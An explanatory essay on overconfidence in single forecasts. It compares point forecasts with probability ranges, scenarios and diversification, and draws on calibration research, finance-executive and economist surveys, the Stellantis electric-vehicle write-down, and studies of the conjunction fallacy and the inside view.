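# Overconfidence in a single forecast of the future, and the alternatives: scenarios, probability ranges and diversification

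## Point forecasts, probability ranges and scenarios

Overconfidence in a single forecast is the habit of acting as though one version of the future were close to certain. Investors, managers and governments have to commit money before they know what will happen, and many rely on one number, such as next year's growth, the sales of a new product or the date a technology will arrive. Even if the number is a sensible best guess, people who lose sight of how far off it could be will build, borrow or invest more than they otherwise would. Psychologists were already reviewing a sizeable literature on overconfidence in the 1970s. Planners and investors can counter it in several ways, chiefly scenario planning (thinking through several different futures), ranges with stated probabilities, and diversification (spreading money so that no single future decides the result).

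### One factory, three forecasts

*Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a large American manufacturer that was planning a new factory. The company asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales, and it designed a highly automated plant around their estimate of 23 to 35 units a day. When a worldwide recession hit, sales dropped well below 23 units a day, the plant ran far below its breakeven point, and the company made enormous losses.

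Suppose first that the staff had given only the middle of their range, 29 units a day. That would have been a point forecast, a single predicted value with no statement of its uncertainty. Suppose also that the company could choose between two designs, with costs invented for this example. The automated plant costs $180,000 a day to run, however much it makes, and earns $10,000 a unit. A simpler plant costs $70,000 a day and earns $5,000 a unit.

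| Units sold per day | Automated plant, daily result | Simpler plant, daily result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −$60,000 | −$10,000 |
| 23 | +$50,000 | +$45,000 |
| 29 | +$110,000 | +$75,000 |
| 35 | +$170,000 | +$105,000 |

At 29 units, the automated plant comes out $35,000 a day ahead, and a manager with only that number has no reason to look further.

A probability range is an interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome, for instance an 80% range of 23 to 35. It lets the manager check the choice at both endpoints. In this example the automated plant is the better choice at both, though only just at 23, so the manager becomes more comfortable with the same decision. Yet there is still one chance in five that sales will land outside an 80% range, and the endpoints don't show how far outside they might land.

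The United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC (2023), describes scenarios as plausible accounts of how the future may develop, based on an internally consistent set of assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. It adds that they are neither predictions nor forecasts. For the factory, one scenario might be steady growth with sales of 29. Another might be a recession in which customers put off their orders and sales fall to 12. The recession scenario shows the manager a possible loss of $60,000 a day, which neither the point forecast nor the range showed. Sales of 12 are a tail risk for this company, meaning an improbable outcome that is far from the expected one and has large consequences.

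The scenarios don't include probabilities, however, and the choice still depends on them. If these two futures were the only ones, the automated plant would earn more on average unless the probability of a recession, *p*, were above 41% (where 50,000 × *p* equals 35,000 × (1 − *p*)). A company that could not survive a long run of $60,000 losses might reasonably pick the simpler plant even if a recession were much less likely than that.

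### Calibration, and being wrong

How much trust a range deserves depends on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often their statements turn out true. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for the US Department of Defense, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explained that if a forecaster is well calibrated, 80% of the statements to which they assign a probability of 0.8 will turn out true in the long run. If only 70% do, the forecaster is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident.

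Ranges allow the same check. Suppose a sales department gives 80% ranges for 50 products, and a year later the actual figure lies inside the range for 30 of them. The department's hit rate, the share of its ranges that contained the outcome, is 60%. Ten products should have surprised it and twenty did. (In laboratory studies the gap is often wider: Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), cite experiments in which 90% ranges held the right answer less than half the time.)

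Researchers also express the gap as a score. One version squares the difference between each stated probability and the share of statements at that level that came true, then averages over all the statements. Zero is a perfect score. Someone who says 0.8 and is right 70% of the time scores (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Someone who says 0.8 and is right 90% of the time also scores 0.01, because squaring removes the sign. To tell overconfidence from excessive caution, one has to compare the stated probabilities with the actual frequencies.

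Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore distinguished calibration from resolution, the ability to sort cases into groups in which the event happens more or less often. A sales department could likewise reach its 80% hit rate by making every range very wide. A planner wants the narrowest range that still achieves the promised hit rate.

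Calibration is judged over many forecasts, so a single miss proves little. Someone can reasonably give a statement a probability of 0.7 and see it turn out false, but if they give 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 come true, their judgement is clearly at fault. One 80% range in five should miss, so the miss in the factory example doesn't by itself show that the marketing staff's range was too narrow. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the range much too narrow, and the size of the shortfall makes that plausible, but only the staff's forecasts for other products could settle it.

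This is also why a wrong forecast differs from an overconfident one. For example, sales over four years might be 80, 90, 110 and 120. One forecaster predicts 100 every year, with an 80% range of 95 to 105. The errors cancel, so the forecasts are right on average, but every outcome falls outside the range, and a company that planned around it would have had a bad surprise every year. A second forecaster predicts 110 every year, with a range of 75 to 145. These forecasts are too high by 10 on average, but every outcome falls within the range.

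A forecaster can reason well and still be poorly calibrated. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023) that calibration scores are a very good guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were, and so to how to do better, but a flawed guide to how rational those judgements were. A test may contain too many deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues. Similarly, if one recession pushes sales of twenty products outside their forecast ranges, counting twenty errors exaggerates the forecaster's fault, because there was only one surprise. Even so, for someone about to build a factory, a low hit rate means the next range should be wider, whatever the cause.

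### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three separate errors, which Moore and Healy distinguished with examples from a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is too high an opinion of one's own performance, as when a student thinks he got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is too high an opinion of one's standing relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the group is overprecise, even though its members were too sure that they had done badly.

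We can picture a belief as a spread of probability over the possible outcomes. Overestimation puts the centre of the spread too high, while overprecision makes the spread too narrow, wherever its centre lies. An executive who is certain that a market will collapse can be as overprecise as one who is certain that it will boom. The subject here is overprecision, the error people make when they treat one forecast as nearly settled.

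The other two errors depend on the task. On hard quizzes people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy ones they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own results and even less about other people's, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially their guesses about others. Overplacement can also depend on how an experiment is set up. In 2005 Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini let participants vote on whether a test or a die roll should decide who won a bonus. When the test was hard and the money was real, most chose the die, apparently because they expected to do worse than others. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) reports an online repeat of the experiment in which nearly three quarters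 chose the test. Overprecision has been more consistent. According to Moore and Healy, the way the question is asked changes the size of the error but does not turn it into excessive doubt.

Researchers need more than a person's best guess to measure overconfidence. Someone who changes a forecast sharply after a piece of news may be reading too much into the news, neglecting what was known before, or holding beliefs that were too concentrated to begin with. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026), which had participants report a probability distribution for the share of red balls in an urn, shows that single numbers give too little information to distinguish many such biases. Likewise, managers who receive only point forecasts from a sales department can find out whether the forecasts run high or low, but not whether the department is too confident in them.

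Researchers disagree about whether some people are overconfident by nature. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, find a stable trait, which they call core overconfidence, underlying all three kinds. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, find some stability across subjects and over time, but little agreement between different measures of overprecision, and more consistent evidence that overconfidence varies with the situation. A firm that believed Lawson, Larrick and Soll might try to hire better-calibrated forecasters. Given Li, Hale and Moore's evidence, it would do better to change how it asks for forecasts, and it would be unwise to choose forecasters by any one test of overprecision.

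### Known and unknown odds

Attaching a probability to a range assumes that someone can work out that probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by where they come from. Some are calculated, like the one-in-six chance of each face of a perfect die. Others come from counting past cases. Nobody can deduce the chance that a building will burn, but insurers can tabulate fires. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they can treat the breakage as a fixed cost. The last kind is only an estimate, such as a manufacturer makes when deciding whether to commit heavily to extra capacity. That decision is so nearly unique that there is no table of similar cases to show the chance of error.

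Knight used "risk" for odds that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. When the odds are known, grouping many cases removes most of the doubt, which is how insurance works. A company that builds one factory has no such group to average over, so its 80% range is a judgement and may be far off. Scenarios don't require odds, so planners can use them where ranges would rest on guesswork, but, as in the earlier factory example, they leave open how much weight each future should get. Spreading a loss helps whether or not people can measure the odds. Knight thought it better for an event to cost a hundred people $1,000 each than to cost one person $100,000.

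Knight did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, and one could in principle count how many past factory extensions had succeeded, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the figure. He put more weight on grouping judgements by the person who made them, as people do when they use past results to assess how well they and others judge. Calibration research does this systematically. It can show how often a particular forecaster's 80% ranges have contained the actual outcome, which is some guide to how reliable the next range will be, though it cannot supply the odds of a recession.

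### From a narrow belief to a large loss

Overprecision leads people to make large commitments, makes them slow to change course when the evidence turns, and then leaves them unprepared for an extreme outcome. Knight described the first of these effects when he observed that action depends as much on people's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. He added that after the decision a man "may go farther and assume that the outcome itself is a certainty".

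The psychologists Albert Mannes and Don Moore found a way to infer that certainty from people's behaviour. Suppose each unit of idle capacity costs a company three times as much as each unit of missed sales. The company should then build less than its best guess of sales, at the level that sales have a 25% chance of falling below. The less sure it is, the further below its best guess it should build. If its belief follows a bell curve centred on 29 units with a standard deviation of 3, it should build 27. If the standard deviation is 10, it should build about 22. An observer can therefore use the size of the adjustment to infer how unsure the company is. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports that participants who estimated uncertain quantities under similarly unequal costs adjusted less than they should have, given what they knew. The more confident they were,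 the less they responded to those costs or to feedback on their accuracy, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*. This makes overconfidence harder to correct, because the people who most needed feedback used it least.

The carmaker Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, is a recent large-scale example. In March 2022, Stellantis (2022) aimed to sell five million battery-electric vehicles in 2030, which were to make up all of its passenger-car sales in Europe and half of its car and light-truck sales in the United States. It also raised its planned battery capacity by 140 gigawatt-hours, to about 400. It began to change course in 2025. In February 2026, Stellantis (2026) announced charges of about €22.2 billion for the second half of 2025. Of this, €14.7 billion came from revising its product plans,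 largely because it now expected far less from electric models, and €2.1 billion came from shrinking its electric supply chain, including battery manufacturing. The chief executive, Antonio Filosa, said the charges largely reflected "the cost of over-estimating the pace of the energy transition".

Overprecision explains only part of what happened. Five million was a target as well as a forecast, and companies set targets partly to push their staff. Filosa also blamed poor execution, and €4.1 billion of the charges were for warranty costs. RTÉ (2026), the Irish broadcaster, pointed to the weakening of electric-vehicle targets in the United States and Europe. Stellantis couldn't control those rules, but a scenario written in 2022 could have described such a change. The same plan committed the company to keeping its break-even point below half of its shipments, which would have protected it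 well if people had bought fewer cars. That helped much less when buyers still wanted cars, but fewer electric ones than the company had planned to build.

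## How far forecasters' ranges fall short

One company's losses cannot show how common this error is, so researchers measure how often many people's ranges contain the true value. A common method goes back to the late 1960s, when two Harvard researchers, Alpert and Raiffa, tried it on their students. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a draft they circulated in 1969, describes how they asked for fractiles, which are values with a stated chance that the truth lies below them. For a quantity such as the number of eggs produced in a year, a student gives the two figures that the truth has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. These figures make a 50% range.

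Half of the true values should have fallen inside these 50% ranges, but only about a third did, according to a draft passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). The outer fractiles were worse. One group of students gave 1% and 99% fractiles and missed 46% of the time, when they should have missed 2%. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% fractiles and still missed 40% of the time. Feedback and a plea to spread the extreme values helped later groups, but two of them still missed 23% of the time.

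People did no better when they had relevant data in front of them, though ignorance of the subject may explain some of the earlier misses. In 1973 T. A. Brown asked 31 people about 14 quantities and gave them extensive historical data for each. To forecast the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they had its value for every quarter since early 1962. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, a range from the lowest to the highest figure in the data would have contained the true value.

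### Finance chiefs and the stock market

The largest test of people who forecast as part of their work comes from Duke University's quarterly survey of senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of mid-size and large American companies. The survey asks about the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, over the next year. Respondents give the return they expect, a lower figure that they think the actual return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a higher figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The lower and higher figures form an 80% range.

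Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed 13,346 of these forecasts from June 2001 to March 2011. The actual return fell inside the range 36.3% of the time. It came in below the range in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, so the executives were not simply too hopeful or too gloomy. The average range was about a third as wide as the one that past returns would have suggested:

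| One-year return on the S&P 500 | Finance chiefs' average answer, 2001–2011 | Historical record, 1950–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Mean | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| 90th percentile | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Width of 80% range | 14.5 points | 42.2 points |

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added surveys up to 2017 and analysed 14,800 forecasts from executives they could identify. The hit rate was about 36% in the first period, as before, but only 24% from the third quarter of 2011 onwards. They report an overall rate of 31.5%, but their table has 4,308 hits in 14,800 forecasts, which is 29%. The average range was 14.3 points wide, compared with 40.6 points in the record from 1950 to 2018, and only 3.5% of the ranges were that wide. Executives who missed widened their next range, but not by nearly enough.

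The average forecast, meanwhile, was almost exactly right, even though about seven ranges in ten missed. Over the longer period the executives expected a return of about 5.0% on average, and the market returned 5.0%. (In the first decade alone, returns came in about three points below the forecasts.)

The narrowness of the ranges is enough on its own to produce a hit rate this low. The standard deviation of actual annual returns over the period was 17.1 points. If returns followed a bell curve with that spread, centred exactly on the forecast, a range 14.3 points wide would extend 7.15 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, either side of the centre and contain about 32% of outcomes. To contain 80%, it would have to be about 44 points wide. The executives' ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 points, less than a third of the actual figure.

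These numbers look more precise than they are, because all the executives in a given survey are forecasting the same return. In the first quarter of 2008, 280 executives gave ranges, and all 280 ranges missed when the market crashed. One-year forecasts made every quarter also overlap, so ten years of surveys contain only about ten separate years of returns. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and put the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 percentage points. That is large, but the gap between 36% and 80% is still more than five times that size. The drop to 24% after 2011 is harder to interpret. The average width of the ranges barely changed between the two studies, so the executives may have been no more confident than before, and returns in those years may just have been further from what they expected.

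Ben-David and colleagues found no significant relation between the executives' forecasts and the returns that followed, so the executives could not justify ranges narrower than the historical record by claiming to tell good years from bad in advance. The crash of 2008 was only part of the problem. Even in the calm markets between June 2003 and November 2006, returns fell within the executives' ranges only 59.1% of the time. In quarters when options prices pointed to above-average turbulence, the figure was 23.0%. The executives did lower the bottom of their ranges in turbulent times, but by too little.

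Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges either. One survey asked how many years it would take for $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. Just over half of respondents came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who were further off did not give noticeably narrower ranges for the stock market. A more serious worry is that only 5% to 8% of the executives approached usually replied. But Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to respond, and executives of large firms, who made up much of the sample, had a slightly higher hit rate than those of small ones (38.0% against 34.2%). A Japanese study of chief executives by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki (2012) also found a hit rate of 36.3%.

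The executives who gave the narrowest ranges for the market, which they don't control, also gave very narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects, which they might know better. The executives' ten-year forecasts were better. Their average 80% range for the yearly return over a decade was 9.4 points wide, compared with 12.4 points in the historical record.

### Professional economists

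The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and is now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collects forecasts from economists whose main job is forecasting. It divides the possible values of growth or inflation into bins, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%, and each economist spreads 100% of probability across them rather than giving a range. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 of these forecasts. On average, the economists were 53% confident that they had picked the right bin, but they were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). In an earlier version of the study, with fewer forecasts, they were right 28% of the time. Even when they put 100% on a single bin, they were right only about two thirds of the time. More experienced economists were right more often but also more confident, so their calibration was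 no better.

It would be a mistake to compare this 23% with the finance chiefs' 36%. The finance chiefs chose the width of their ranges and were supposed to be right 80% of the time. The economists had to work with bins of a fixed width, and nobody can often hit a very narrow bin. The evidence of overconfidence is the gap between 53% and 23%, and even the size of that gap depends on the bins. Imagine an economist who believes that her errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, when it is really 1.7. If her forecast sits in the middle of a bin and errors follow a bell curve, her results would be:

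| Width of bin | Probability she states | How often she is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 28% | 12% | 16 points |
| 1 point | 52% | 23% | 29 points |
| 2 points | 85% | 44% | 40 points |

She is equally overconfident in every row. With one-point bins, she looks much like the average economist in the survey, but half-point bins, which the survey used for core inflation in 2024, would make her look almost twice as good. A measure based on one bin also leaves out how the economist spread the rest of the probability. In a similar survey by the European Central Bank, respondents spread their probability over nearly six bins on average, according to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024).

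*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares economists' uncertainty with their actual errors in forecasting growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. Del Negro and two colleagues estimated the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each forecast from the full spread of probabilities the economist gave. If economists judge their uncertainty correctly, the ratio of squared error to variance should average one, and a higher ratio means they are overconfident. The ratio was between two and four for forecasts between one and two years ahead. It was below one for forecasts less than a year ahead, so over short periods economists were, if anything, more accurate than they thought.

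Because the errors are squared, a ratio of four means that errors were twice as large as the economists expected. If the errors followed a bell curve, the economists' 80% ranges would contain the outcome about 48% of the time at a ratio of four and about 64% of the time at a ratio of two. On the same scale, the finance chiefs' ratio is nearly ten (17.1 divided by 5.5, squared). The comparison is rough, since share prices are not growth rates, but it suggests that the economists were much less overconfident than the finance chiefs.

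In Del Negro's results, the ratio for growth was clearly above one only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error included one however far ahead the forecast was, so the data don't rule out good calibration. Leaving out the pandemic changed the size of the overconfidence but not the overall pattern.

The improvement at short distances makes sense because the survey asks about calendar years, and an economist who forecasts this year's growth in the fourth quarter has already seen most of the year. The economists' stated uncertainty was of little help for decisions such as whether to build a factory, which require looking several years ahead. Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) shows that when an economist gave a wider spread for growth more than a year ahead, the eventual error was no larger on average.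 Wider spreads did go with larger errors when the forecast was for three quarters ahead or less.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) compares the economists' single-number forecasts of inflation with those of American households. The two groups had broadly similar calibration, which for single-number forecasts is how closely outcomes match the forecasts on average at each level. The economists were better at telling high-inflation years from low ones, the skill called resolution in the earlier discussion of rain forecasts. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, trace the economists' errors to too much trust in their private information, as opposed to public data.

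### Are narrow ranges a reasonable answer?

Some researchers think these results reflect how people answer questions more than what they believe. If a friend asks when you will arrive for dinner, "about half past five" is a more useful reply than "between five and eight", even though it is more likely to be wrong. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued in 1995 that people who give ranges also give up some accuracy to be informative. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern have since developed the idea into a defence of narrow ranges.

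In their model, the value people place on an answer is the probability that it is true, multiplied by *J* raised to the share of alternatives that it rules out. *J* represents how much the speaker cares about being informative. Suppose a factory's daily sales could fall in any of ten equal bands between 0 and 50 units. Its sales manager is 90% sure that sales will be between 15 and 40, which rules out half of the bands, and 60% sure that they will be between 25 and 35, which rules out eight of the ten. If *J* is 1, informativeness has no effect, and the wide range has a value of 0.9 and the narrow one 0.6. If *J* is 5, the wide range has a value of 0.9 × 5^0.5, or about 2.0, and the narrow one 0.6 × 5^0.8, or about 2.2, so the manager gives the narrow range even though her beliefs may be perfectly calibrated.

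This would explain some odd findings. People give ranges about equally wide whether researchers ask for 75% or 99%, as Alpert and Raiffa's students did with their outer fractiles. When experimenters asked people for ten 90% ranges and then asked how many were right, the average answer was about six, so people evidently didn't believe they had given 90% ranges. Dorst and Mandelkern add that people would have to make their ranges 5 to 17 times as wide to be right 90% of the time, and that such answers would be useless in ordinary conversation.

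The explanation depends on the form of the question, so we can test it by changing the form. A researcher can ask for a value that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, and separately for one that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. Each reply is a single number, and a low number is as definite as a high one, so people gain nothing by moving the two closer together. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman tried both forms in 2004. When they asked for an 80% range outright, it contained the answer 39% of the time, compared with 57% when they asked for the two ends separately. Changing the form of the question therefore removed 18 points of the 41-point shortfall and left 23.

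The Duke survey asks for the two ends of the range separately, and its hit rates are lower still. An executive who writes −13% as the lower figure is being just as specific as one who writes −3%. A wish to be informative is even less likely to explain the results of the economists' survey, because respondents don't choose a range at all, but they were still overconfident about growth more than a year and a half ahead. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, also found overconfidence when people spread probability over the possible values. They concluded that people know they lack information but don't know how much to widen the spread to reflect that. In the experiments on unequal costs described earlier, people adjusted their estimates too little even though being informative earned them nothing.

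The defence still has some merit. Both ends of the Duke range are on the same form, with the expected return between them, so some executives may well have thought of them as one range and tried to make it useful. Most of these studies also didn't pay people for good calibration. This is hard to do, because someone paid for every hit will give enormous ranges, and someone paid for being right exactly nine times out of ten can give nine enormous ranges and one that is sure to miss. The desire to be informative probably explains part of the error, particularly in quizzes where people are asked outright for a range. But a company that takes "80%" literally will be surprised just as often, whether its staff were overconfident or only trying to be helpful.

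Researchers can also compare very different forecasters by asking each for a whole distribution. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, has designed a study that uses this method to compare people with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It measures how far, on average, the values in each reported distribution are from their mean. If that distance is smaller than in the true distribution, the person or model is too certain.

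### Forecasters who do better

Narrow ranges are common in other fields too. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports on a survey in which experts gave 75% ranges for four outcomes, including deaths and infections by the end of the year. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside those ranges. Laypeople did worse, even those who scored in the top quarter on a test of numeracy. This is much weaker evidence than the finance surveys, because there were only four outcomes and the pandemic was more severe than most of the experts predicted. But experts' ranges were also too narrow in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when they predicted more cases than occurred.

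*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) reports an exception. People in a three-year tournament put probabilities on world events, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Probabilities for specific events tend to produce less overconfidence than ranges do, so the result doesn't show that the same people would have given good ranges.

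Weather forecasters did give accurate ranges. In two experiments in the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked them for 75% ranges for temperatures, using fractiles much as Alpert and Raiffa had. The ranges contained the actual temperature 73% of the time in one experiment and 79% in the other. Forecasters had similarly good results with rain, which Murphy credited to their growing experience with probabilities. A weather forecaster makes much the same forecast every day and learns the outcome within a day or two. A finance chief who forecasts the market a year ahead waits a year for each result, and a company may build only one factory in a decade.

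## Why one story persuades and contrary evidence is discounted

People tend to judge a forecast by how coherent its story is, and once they believe the story, they often give contrary evidence too little weight. These tendencies help explain why a finance chief is so sure of her forecast to begin with and why a miss changes her next range so little, neither of which slow feedback explains.

### Why detail is persuasive

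Two events together are never more probable than either one alone. A flood that follows an earthquake is still a flood, so "a flood" must be at least as likely as "an earthquake and a flood". People often judge the combination to be more likely, an error that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

An experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 tested how added detail affects probability estimates. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric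 mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion could not make the forecast more likely, but it more than tripled the average estimate. Participants also gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a higher probability when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36% against 0.22%).

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that forecasters reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion" can't explain the result, because each group saw only one statement and had nothing to contrast it with. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. Another of their experiments supports this. They asked students whether it was more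 probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Age and heart attacks are linked, and 58% chose the more detailed statement. When the man over 55 was someone unrelated to Mr F., only 29% did.

The same habit makes plans look safer than they are. Suppose a new factory will succeed only if six things happen: the permits arrive, the builders finish on time, the machines work, the company finds enough staff, a supplier delivers and customers place the orders they have promised. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A manager who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely. The 74% chance of failure is easy to miss because it is spread across six possible failures that each seem unlikely. For the plan to have an 80% chance of success, each step would need a chance of more than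 96%.

The 26% figure holds only if the six steps are independent. If a strong economy would bring about all of them and a weak one would prevent them all, the chance of success could be as high as 80%. A planner therefore has to consider what the steps have in common as well as how likely each one is.

People also become more confident in an outcome just by explaining how it might come about. Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found this in studies that asked people to explain or imagine a possibility. Koehler argued that people do this by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and checking how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they look for different information, interpret it differently and neglect the alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown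 that explanations raise confidence. So if a company asks its marketing staff to write up how sales could reach 29 units a day, the staff will probably believe in that figure more afterwards, even if they have learned nothing new about the customers.

Big Think's *Why Confidence Is Hazardous* quotes Kahneman: "Confidence is a feeling, one determined mostly by the coherence of the story". He had obtained the data on individual traders' results that an investment firm used to calculate their bonuses. The traders' success turned out to be almost entirely luck, but they and their superiors kept believing that some of them were more skilled than others.

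### The inside view

A planner who looks only at the details of the current plan is taking what Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call the inside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, they argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique, so they base predictions on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past. The outside view starts from those statistics, which show how similar projects turned out.

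Kahneman learned the difference from a project of his own, and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the story. In 1976 he was working with a team writing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the team had an outline of the syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

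Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development on the team, how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had given up. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but he had not used it. The team carried on without discussing his figures further, and finished about eight years later.

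Even the longest estimate, 30 months, was little more than a third of the shortest time that Fox could remember. This is only one case, and Fox was working from memory, so the close match between his figures and the eight years may have been partly luck. The team's response is more revealing. Its members were experts in exactly this kind of mistake, and none of them disputed that the figures were relevant, but they did not change the plan.

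### The reward for sounding certain

Someone who has doubts may still have good reason to hide them. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers sold their advice to other participants. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment by Moore in which people guessed weights and could buy advice. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The trend toward more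 precise answers disappeared when each buyer could only accept or decline the advice of a single adviser.

One reason may be that buyers treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Paul Price and Eric Stone found that people believed that more confident financial advisers knew more and had been right more often, even when they hadn't, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

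A forecast can be persuasive even when it comes with a range. In the 11 studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, tested whether people act on a forecast that comes with a range. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a forecast, usually of a sports result, and then saw someone else's. Half saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points between them. The others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it included a range, though the difference was not always statistically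 significant.

These results are compatible because the participants faced different choices. Moore's buyers chose between rival advisers, some of whom sounded surer than others, while Gaertig and Simmons's participants chose between their own forecast and one adviser's. A sales department that is the only source of a company's forecasts can probably give honest ranges without losing influence. A consultant bidding against two others has more to fear from a rival who names a single figure.

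### How far a belief should move

Once someone believes a forecast, contrary evidence should make them less sure of it. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 99% belief has odds of 99 to 1, and a 70% belief has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. The rule is:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

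Suppose a company is 99% sure that demand for its product will keep growing, which means odds of 99 to 1. Three pieces of bad news then arrive, each four times as likely if the forecast is false as if it is true. If they are independent, each divides the odds by four, so together they divide them by 64. The odds fall to about 1.55 to 1, a probability of 61%.

| Initial belief | After one piece | After two | After three |
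|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 86% | 61% |
| 90% | 69% | 36% | 12% |
| 70% | 37% | 13% | 4% |

If each piece of bad news divides the odds that a forecast is right by four, a manager who began 70% sure should think it more likely wrong than right after the first piece. One who began 99% sure should still think it more likely right than wrong after the third. So a person who is slow to change their mind may be weighing the evidence correctly, and their only mistake may be having started out 99% sure. This holds only if the three pieces are separate. If they were three newspaper reports of the same cancelled order, the odds should fall by a factor of four, not 64.

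A very confident person may also stop looking for new information. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, note that this can be sensible when gathering information takes effort, but it can leave people stuck with a poor first guess. They describe an experiment in which Bruner and Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus, ending equally sharp for everyone. Less than a quarter of the people who started with very blurred pictures eventually identified them, compared with more than half of those who started with slightly blurred ones.

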